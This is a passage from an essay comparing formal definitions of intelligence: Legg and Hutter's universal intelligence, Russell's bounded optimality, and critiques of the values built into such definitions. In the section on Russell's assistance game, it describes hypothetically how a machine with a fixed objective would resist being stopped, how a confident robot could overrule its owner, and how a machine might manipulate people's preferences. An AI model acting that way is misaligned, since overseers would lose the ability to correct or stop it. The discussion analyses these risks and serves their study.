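Some of these researchers present their definitions only as a shared vocabulary. Morris and colleagues, for instance, want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Anyone designing a scale for risk must decide which risks matter most. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite sociologists who found that common scales help large institutions coordinate and automate decisions, while less powerful groups often resist by insisting that some things can't be measured.

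Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a definition can contain values without being flawed. They want researchers to state their values and to give the people AI will affect a say in them, for example through citizens' assemblies. They doubt that openness is enough, because most people lack the expertise to look at a technical choice and come up with an alternative they would prefer. They compare this with climate science, where developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of an influential summary for policymakers.

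Their survey shows that values influence which definition people choose, but it doesn't always show that the definition itself contains a value judgement. Seismologists measure earthquakes partly because earthquakes kill people, but someone who didn't care about the deaths would measure the same magnitude. Similarly, someone could apply OpenAI's definition by looking up wages, without believing that paid work matters more than unpaid care. The contestable step is treating the result as the mark of intelligence, or as the aim of a whole field.

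In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) concede that the label "True Intelligence" is praise, but maintain that the conditions for it are not. One condition is that a system can revise a single body of knowledge without retraining, and whether it can do so does not depend on anyone's approval. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that its formula measures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, and still measures a real physical quantity if it is not.

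Exact concepts can lose the overtones of everyday words, as "20 degrees" drops the approval in "pleasantly warm". But temperature is also, in an example from Chen, a highly fruitful concept because it occurs in many important laws, so people can understand a temperature through those laws without relying on how warmth feels. Nobody has found comparable laws about universal intelligence, so readers understand a high score mainly through the word "intelligence". If Legg and Hutter had called their measure "simplicity-weighted expected reward", the mathematics would be the same, but far fewer people would see a higher score as an obvious goal for AI. The approval therefore comes mostly from the name and from the use of the score as a target. Legg and Hutter can't simply give up the name, because they defend the formula as an account of what experts mean by intelligence.

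### What people disagree about

In a 2014 newspaper article, Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and two others wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave objects that for most of the past two thousand years people would probably have considered this plainly false. In the eighteenth century, people ranked hard work and frugality highest, and even Galton thought that achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability. The psychologist Ian Deary points out that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism.

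These examples show reasonable disagreement about how much intelligence matters, which is different from disagreement about what it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that researchers lack an agreed definition because their values conflict, but that seems too simple. Subasioglu and Subasioglu suggest that competing definitions may answer different questions that use the same word. Someone who defines intelligence as fast learning and someone who defines it as achievement might each value fast learning and achievement equally.

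The conflict of values has practical consequences when a field has to choose one definition as its goal, because money and effort spent on one kind of system can't be spent on another. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has led to controversy instead of shared goals, and that researchers disagree about what AGI is and make different assumptions about goals and risks.

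### Eugenics and the movement to build AGI

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which hopes to enhance or surpass human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, that discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ persist in these movements, and that the movements' billionaire supporters have driven much of the funding for AGI.

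Most of this concerns movements rather than definitions. Gebru says in the transcript of Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that her main interest was "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". The evidence is largely statements by prominent people, shared memberships and funding sources. It may help explain why people want to build AGI, but it can't show that a particular formula is biased. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

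The movements and the formal definitions overlap somewhat. Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 as the title of a book Goertzel was editing. Gebru also sees "utilitarian maximizing" as a common thread in the movements. However, utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should produce as much total welfare as possible. The utility function in a formal definition can represent generous, selfish or pointless goals equally well, so using one does not commit anybody to utilitarianism.

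A smaller part of Gebru and Torres's case concerns definitions. They argue in their abstract that engineers can properly test a system with a specific application for safety, but not an "undefined" system like AGI. Legg and Hutter's exact definition does not solve this problem, because a safety engineer needs to know what a system is for, and a measure that covers every computable task does not single out any use.

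The usual reply to historical criticism is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and nobody thinks correlation is unsound for that reason. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a finding because of who made it, but it is less effective for definitions, which are proposals that people judge partly by their usefulness. If earlier rankings of intelligence did great harm, that bears on whether a new ranking would be useful and how people should use it. History may also have made some assumptions seem more natural than they are. Cave quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who criticised treating intelligence as a single thing with one number for each person. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives each agent one number, so they need a reason for this that does not rely on the tradition of IQ testing.

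### Success and goodness

Critics could find four values in Legg and Hutter's formula: putting success above other virtues, putting individual achievement above cooperation, controlling one's surroundings, and treating all goals as comparable.

Success is the clearest case, because only reward affects the score. Honesty and patience count only in environments where they lead to more reward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term *instrumentality thesis* for the underlying view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. Under this thesis, a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent. They would like researchers to consider machines that can also question the goals people give them, an ability closer to what Aristotle called practical wisdom than to what he called cleverness.

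Legg and Hutter's defenders can reply that the definition deliberately separates ability from goodness. If intelligence included good aims, it would be contradictory to warn that a very intelligent machine might do terrible things. The definition would also carry more contestable values, because someone would have to decide which aims are good. The separation is therefore sensible for describing agents, but it does not support treating a high score as a sufficient reason to build a system or put it in charge.

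### Cooperation with and without retaliation

Legg and Hutter's formula scores a single agent on its own rewards, which seems to favour individual achievement. Their supporters can answer that many environments reward cooperation, and that an agent can be a firm or another group.

Suppose an agent and a partner play ten rounds, and in each round both choose to share or grab. If both share, each gets 0.06. If only one grabs, the grabber gets 0.10 and the other gets nothing. If both grab, each gets 0.02. One kind of partner shares in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move, while another kind always shares.

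| Agent | Total with a partner who copies | Total with a partner who always shares |
|---|---|---|
| Always shares | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always grabs | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Sharing is clearly better with the partner who copies, so the formula does reward cooperation. But the best strategy with that partner is to share nine times and grab in the last round, for a total of 0.64. With the partner who always shares, the best strategy is to grab every time. The agent scores highest by cooperating only when its partner can retaliate, and the partner's losses do not affect its score.

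Another environment could use the average of both players' earnings as the agent's reward, which would make sharing best with either partner. The set of all computable environments includes this game too, but its program has to combine two sets of earnings, so it is probably a little longer and carries less weight. The formula therefore includes goals that take in other people's interests but gives them no extra weight.

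### Control of the surroundings

Cave describes a long association between intelligence, technology and the conquest of nature. He suggests that this association encourages people to expect AI to solve problems such as climate change, when the better solution might be to consume less. The formal framework might seem to reflect the same attitude, since it defines an environment as whatever the agent acts on.

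This criticism is weaker than the one about cooperation. An agent rewarded for being warm can turn up the heating, put on a jumper or burn the neighbour's furniture. The formula scores all three the same if they keep the agent equally warm and nothing else affects the reward, so it does not distinguish between changing the world and adapting to it. It is therefore more open to the criticism that it ignores every effect the reward leaves out than to the criticism that it favours control.

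### One scale for every goal

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) point out that the formula also assumes success in one environment can be compared with success in another, because it gives each environment a weight and adds up the results. They call people who accept this assumption *intelligence realists*. *Pluralists* believe there are many kinds of intelligence and no common standard for ranking them.

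The desert ant finds its way home by tracking the direction and distance it has travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where animals do better to rely on landmarks. A realist would say that both methods solve the same problem of finding a path. A pluralist would answer that "finding a path" is a human description, and that different animals in different surroundings face different problems. Pluralists also argue that any abstract target contains assumptions about what counts as utility.

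Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a considerable drawback. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, every surviving species qualifies, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A realist can also add up scores without claiming that the goals are equally worthwhile, just as a decathlon combines running and throwing. But someone has to decide how many points each performance earns, and a different points table can produce a different winner. The axioms of expected utility do not settle this choice, because they concern one agent's preferences and do not specify how to weigh one task against another.

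Legg and Hutter use program length to decide how much success in one environment counts relative to another, so that no examiner's preferences affect the weighting. Their defenders can add that universal computation favours no culture, since a program's length does not vary between countries and an agent does not need to know a particular language or school curriculum. This is an advantage over IQ questions that depend on vocabulary or general knowledge.

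However, program length depends on the reference machine, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects the preference for simplicity altogether. The weights also affect what the measure covers. If describing a human community takes 100 bits more than describing a plain puzzle, the community has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the puzzle's weight. The measure therefore treats cultures alike partly by giving almost no weight to anything cultural. Whether that is neutral depends on whether one considers understanding other people central to intelligence or just one skill among many.

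### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Another objection comes from Russell, an AI researcher, who calls the standard model of giving machines a fixed objective "a mistake" in *If We Succeed*. He considers the model's definition of intelligence perfectly reasonable for humans but not for machines, because their objectives come from people who can rarely state everything they care about. An incomplete objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine, which is better at achieving the stated objective and at preventing interference.

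Cave explains such worries differently, suggesting that people who have long justified their power by their intelligence might naturally expect more intelligent machines to dominate them. This may well explain why some people find the fear compelling, but it does not refute Russell's argument, which assumes only a competent machine with a wrong objective. The argument's origin does not determine whether it is true, just as Galton's views do not determine the truth of psychometrics.

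Russell's alternative is a machine that pursues human objectives without knowing exactly what they are. He describes the interaction as an *assistance game* between a person and a robot. The person knows what she wants, and the robot starts with a prior over her objectives and learns more about them from her choices, requests and commands.

Suppose a robot is considering whether to clear out its owner's attic. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she would be pleased, with a utility of 10, and a 30% chance that she would be upset about losing her keepsakes, with a utility of −20. Going ahead without asking has an expected utility of

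0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the robot asks first and she stops it whenever she would be upset, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore has a reason to let her stop it. If its objective were fixed, so that an empty attic was worth 10 whatever she thought, letting her stop it could only lower its expected utility.

The advantage of asking depends on the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. With the original probabilities, asking is still worth about 6.4. But if the robot is 99% sure that she would be pleased, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking only about 9.4, so it should not ask. A robot can therefore have good reason to overrule a fallible person once it is confident enough, which is dangerous if its confidence is misplaced. Russell recognises that people make mistakes and that a machine has to allow for them. For example,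 it should not conclude that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose.

Russell writes that the problem requires "a change in the definition of AI itself", from machines that optimise a given objective to machines that benefit people. That change affects what engineers should build more than what intelligence means. The robot in the attic example still chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but the utilities are its owner's. Unlike Legg and Hutter's agent, which receives its reward at every step, the robot never observes its owner's utility directly. An examiner who knew what the owner wanted could still score the robot by the same arithmetic. Russell's objection therefore gives a strong reason not to make goal achievement the aim of AI research, but little reason to think that goal achievement is a wrong measure of ability.

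His alternative also leaves many of the questions about values open. Russell asks what a machine should do when people's interests conflict, whether the preferences of evil people should count, and which preferences matter if someone's wishes change over time. He warns that a machine might subtly change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would go further, because they think solving a social problem requires people to work out together what they should want, rather than finding the best way to satisfy fixed preferences. In their view, a machine that only infers people's current preferences cannot do that for them.

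## The case for definitions that can be calculated

Russell objected to defining intelligence as perfect rationality because no machine could achieve it. He argued that researchers can build on each other's results when they share a precise target. A target that no machine can reach, however, gives designers no guidance. He concluded that AI needs a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution". Legg and Hutter instead defined the ideal first and accepted that any test of it would be imperfect.

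### Shared targets

Making theories precise can expose duplicates without making the theories easier to test. Russell recalls that when he was a student, the physicist Chris Llewellyn Smith was translating all 81 grand unified theories then in existence into mathematical logic. After translating 64, he had found only three distinct theories, so many physicists had unknowingly published the same theory. Two of the three had no observable consequences, and testing the third would have taken about 10³¹ years.

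Vague terms in AI hide both duplication and differences. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists eight things that "generality" can mean, such as performing many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input. Two groups could therefore both report that their systems had become more general without having any results to compare. The paper recommends defining specific, measurable properties before arguing that they are desirable, even though it opposes making a single definition the field's goal.

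Yet AI has grown quickly without an agreed definition. AI100's *Defining AI*, from the 2016 report of a long-running Stanford University study, suggests that the lack of one "probably has helped the field to grow", and that researchers have followed a rough sense of direction instead. Nobody can check this impression, because there is no second field of AI that started with an agreed definition.

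Researchers did share precise tasks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did unusually well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Later researchers used the same photographs, so they could work out how much computation it took to match AlexNet. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount has fallen by a factor of about three a year, or about 59,000 over ten years. Nobody had to define intelligence to measure this. Russell is right that shared, precise targets help research accumulate, but a task can be such a target.

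### Ideals that nobody can reach

Russell calls perfect rationality "just a nonstarter" as an objective. Russell and Subramanian complained in 1995 that it imposed "fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements", so people who built AI systems often ignored the theory and worked by trial and error. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought researchers should first establish what a machine could do in principle and deal with speed later. Russell and Subramanian consider this probably correct for the early years. They suspect that the resulting designs are poor starting points for finding the best program for a finite machine, but admit that they have not proved it.

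Engineers do use some ideals that they can't reach. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI with thermodynamics, which does not immediately show anyone how to build a modern engine. But thermodynamics does supply a useful limit. The largest share of its heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can therefore reach at most 50%. If it manages 35%, its designer knows how much room is left. Raising the hot temperature to 900 kelvin lifts the limit to 67%, so the formula also suggests where to look for improvements.

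No real engine reaches the limit, but anyone can calculate it. Russell's premise is too strong as it stands, because an unreachable target can guide designers if they can measure their distance from it. They can't do this with AIXI, because nobody can calculate its score or the score of a real agent.

Bounded optimality often fails this test too. A best program exists for every finite machine, but nobody knows how well that program would do on a realistic computer. Russell and Subramanian could measure how far an agent falls short of the best program only in very simple cases, such as their mail sorter.

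### Having a solution and finding it

Requiring a solution does not rule out much. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* cites press reports from December 2024 that, under an agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved artificial general intelligence only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could apply this definition, but profits also depend on prices, competitors and luck. Russell and Subramanian guard against such cases by adding that the chosen property should be something people care about.

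A solution may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose someone asks for the program with the highest universal intelligence among all those that fit on a particular laptop. Only finitely many programs fit, so at least one must have the top score. This target meets Russell's requirement, but nobody could find the program by comparing scores, because the scores are not computable.

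Russell's advice is more useful than the requirement itself. He recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can solve the problem completely. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman had suggested a different restriction in 1987, keeping the environment simple enough for perfect rationality to be feasible. A machine in such an environment always chooses perfectly, but only because its designers have removed the hard choices. Bounded optimality lets designers keep those choices because it requires the machine only to do as well as it can.

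### How to fool a fixed list of tests

Legg and Hutter defend the order of their work by comparing intelligence to randomness. In their comparison, a patterned sequence passes every test on a fixed list.

Someone could build such a sequence by a simple method. Each test works like a gambler who bets on the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, at even odds, by a fixed rule and without going into debt. A gambler who has found a pattern keeps getting richer. Suppose there are three gamblers with $1 each. Before writing each digit, the builder works out how much money the three would have in total after a 0 and after a 1. At even odds, whatever they would gain from one digit they would lose from the other. If a 1 would raise their total from $3.00 to $3.20, a 0 would lower it to $2.80, so the builder writes a 0.

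If the builder always chooses this way, the total never rises, so no gambler ever has more than $3 and the sequence passes all three tests. But a short program containing the gamblers' rules can print the whole sequence, so the sequence is not random. The same method works for a million tests.

The 960-line program that scored close to the human average on IQ tests also supports Legg and Hutter's warning about fixed tests.

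Their argument is weaker against bounded optimality, which is not a list of tests. A program that does best across a wide class of environments meets the definition without exploiting a gap in it. The argument is stronger if the class is small and known in advance, because the best program may then be a table of stored answers.

Researchers who study randomness also use bounded definitions. Cryptographers want long sequences that a computer can generate from a short secret key. Such sequences have low Kolmogorov complexity, so the ideal definition of randomness excludes them. Cryptographers instead require that no reasonably fast program can tell the sequences from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this standard, but cryptographers can prove that anyone who breaks certain generators could also factor large numbers. Mathematicians still use the ideal definition for other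 purposes.

### Limits that may change

Legg and Hutter also object to writing today's computing limits into a definition, which is why they rejected Smith's restriction to problems in P.

This objection is somewhat persuasive, because a limit that looks permanent may only reflect the best algorithms known so far. A definition of intelligence that relied on such a limit would need rewriting if someone found a faster algorithm.

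The objection applies only to definitions that fix a particular limit. Bounded optimality avoids it because its formula takes the machine as an input, which lets the user supply the limit.

### Scales and design targets

The disagreement is partly about what a definition is for. Legg and Hutter want a scale that can compare any two agents, while Russell and Subramanian want a target for someone designing one agent. A score on Legg and Hutter's scale doesn't identify the best program for a particular machine, and the best program for a slow machine may still score low.

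The two aims still overlap. Legg and Hutter write that a definition should ideally be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test", and they name incomputability as the main drawback of theirs. They also want AI researchers to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence for the computation they use, which is close to Russell's question. Russell and Subramanian propose to characterise the whole field of AI as the study of bounded optimality, but add that this claim may not hold up over time.

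### What each definition has produced

If the aims differ, a fair way to compare the definitions is by what researchers have done with them.

| Result | Universal intelligence and AIXI | Bounded optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | AIXI's top score, its incomputability and its dependence on the reference machine | The best programs for simple agents, and one program that suits many kinds of deadline |
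| Algorithms | MC-AIXI-CTW | A fast method for choosing which procedures to run, and related methods for controlling search in games |
| Tests | AIQ | None that compares different kinds of agent |
| Predictions about people | None with a clear success | The timing of responses and eye movements in experiments |
| Upper bounds | The best possible average performance across all computable environments | The best performance of a simple agent on a given machine |

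Some results connect bounded optimality with the rest of computer science. Russell and Subramanian proved that the usual standard for an efficient algorithm is a special case of their looser, asymptotic version of bounded optimality. In this case, a wrong answer is worth nothing and a correct answer is worth less the longer it takes. Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell showed how to divide time among the parts of a larger program. If the parts form a suitable tree, the work of finding the best division grows only in proportion to the size of the program. These results are useful parts of a theory of design, but they do not come close to a design for a generally capable agent.

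In psychology, *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) treats human thinking as the best use of limited computation. It argues that models built this way can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. For example, someone who estimates a price by making small adjustments to the first number that comes to mind will be biased towards that number, but may save enough effort to make the bias worthwhile.

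Universal intelligence has no comparable record with people, though it allows some exact questions about them. Legg and Hutter point out that if feasible machines had a maximum score and humans exceeded it, human thought would have to involve something no computer can do. But nobody knows of such a maximum or can calculate a human score to compare with it.

The theory's upper bounds are more secure. Genewein and colleagues use it to describe the most that any system could learn from a given amount of data. They also list limits from physics, logic and complexity theory, but acknowledge that these do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. The bounds rule out an all-powerful machine but are too loose for most practical forecasts.

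Neither definition has driven the main advances in AI. A simpler measure, log-loss, has had far more influence on how developers train language models. It measures how much probability a model gave to the text that came next. If the model gave the right word a probability of 1/4, its loss is 2 bits, and if it gave 1/2, its loss is 1 bit. Developers can calculate log-loss quickly, and researchers have found *scaling laws* that describe how it falls as computation and data increase. Genewein and colleagues report that these laws have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, though simple versions sometimes fail.

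This success supports Russell's preference for calculable targets better than any result from work on bounded optimality. But log-loss measures prediction, and few people would accept it as a definition of intelligence. Log-loss is also closely related to Solomonoff's theory, so the ideal approach can help explain why log-loss works so well.

### A guide to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use universal intelligence to discuss AI beyond human level but say their use of the score is "not literal". They place artificial general intelligence at roughly the level of a median person, superintelligence above large groups of experts, and AIXI at the top of the scale. Because the measure is continuous, they see no need for exact thresholds. The first two positions are defined by human performance, while the formula supplies the idea that testing systems on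 ever wider sets of tasks leads towards a definite limit.

They also use it to answer a worry about "solipsistic superintelligence", a system that becomes very capable without learning to cooperate. In principle, a high score requires good performance on cooperative tasks, since the computable tasks include them. In practice, they say, developers will need careful training and evaluation that goes beyond scoring systems on many "mostly static tasks".

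That description of current practice is good evidence that developers measure progress with task benchmarks, because it comes from Google DeepMind researchers who know the formal alternative well. The researchers also use benchmarks in their forecasts, including through benchmark stitching, which combines results from different tests to compare models over time. OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closer to a formal definition, because Chollet's ideas inspired the games, but they measure performance in the games rather than the value of his formula. No leading developer appears to publish a score calculated from a formal definition of intelligence, though companies may have measurements they do not report.

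### When a proxy takes over

A measure that people can calculate may displace what it was meant to measure. The Hutter Prize, which Legg and Hutter describe, rewards programs for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. The reasoning is that better prediction makes the file smaller, and predicting text well requires knowledge of language and the world. When they wrote in 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's predictions were good enough to compress it to about 1 bit. But as Legg and Hutter note, a young child knows a great deal about dealing with the world that would hardly help to compress an encyclopedia. A definition of intelligence as compression would barely count that knowledge.

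*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that benchmarks already have this effect. High scores bring money and prestige even if test answers have leaked into the training data or the model does badly in real use. The paper is somewhat sceptical even of ARC, because media attention encourages developers to chase the score.

Legg and Hutter reasonably reply that a definition separate from the measure lets researchers recognise a bad proxy. Someone who defines intelligence as compression, for example, has no grounds for calling a compression program unintelligent. Russell could answer that people who adopt an uncomputable definition have to use proxies anyway, and cannot calculate how far each proxy departs from the definition. Together, these arguments favour keeping an ideal definition for criticising tests and using several calculable measures for everyday work.

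### Fixing the concept too early

Another objection is that a precise definition may shut out rival definitions before anyone has explored them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who found that once organisations build a common measure into their work, people take it for granted and it begins to shape what it measures. This has happened with grades of grain and university rankings. A university that wants to rise in a ranking has a reason to change in whatever ways the ranking rewards.

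Something similar may have happened with self-driving cars. Engineers introduced standard levels of automation to make communication easier. Critics argue that the levels also promoted a single vision of future transport, led by experts and centred on technology.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* notes that researchers sidelined deep learning for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems. If the field had adopted a formal definition of intelligence in the 1980s, it might well have required logical plans, which would have made neural networks look even less relevant. But researchers neglected deep learning without an agreed definition, so the example shows the danger of everyone backing the same approach more clearly than the danger of precision. Russell and Subramanian at least treated their definition as provisional, and hoped that if it was wrong,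 refuting it would lead to a better one.

The paper's remedy is to pursue many specific goals, chosen openly and with the people they affect, and to divide computing power more evenly among them. It accepts that some problems, such as the climate crisis, may require consensus. This pluralism is compatible with calculable definitions, since each goal can have its own. But it makes results harder to combine, and it lets a company report whichever measure makes its product look best unless the company has to choose in advance. Russell's case for a shared target still applies to people working on the same goal.

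### Assumptions that anyone can check

Legg and Hutter remark that because they stated their definition mathematically, criticisms of it can be "equally clear and precise". Hibbard later showed, for example, how one choice of reference machine could give nearly all the weight to chess, and Leike and Hutter showed how another could stop AIXI from exploring. Nobody could have proved such results about an informal definition that refers only to "a wide range of environments".

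A calculable definition makes criticism easier still, because a critic can change an assumption and work out what happens. Research on fairness, for example, has produced several mathematical definitions that conflict with one another. Suppose a bank uses a test that approves 80% of the applicants who would repay a loan and 20% of those who would not, and that these rates are the same in two groups of 100 people.

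| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 10 | 16 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The bank's test is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if it means that approval should be equally reliable in both groups. People could believe they agreed while they used only the word "fair", but the arithmetic shows that the bank has to choose between the two definitions.

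Definitions of intelligence contain similar hidden choices, such as how much a second of delay should count against a correct answer. In the earlier example of the quick, medium and exact programs, reducing that penalty from 1 point to 0.1 changed which program was best. Readers can dispute the penalty only if they can see it, and the final ranking alone doesn't show that a choice was made.
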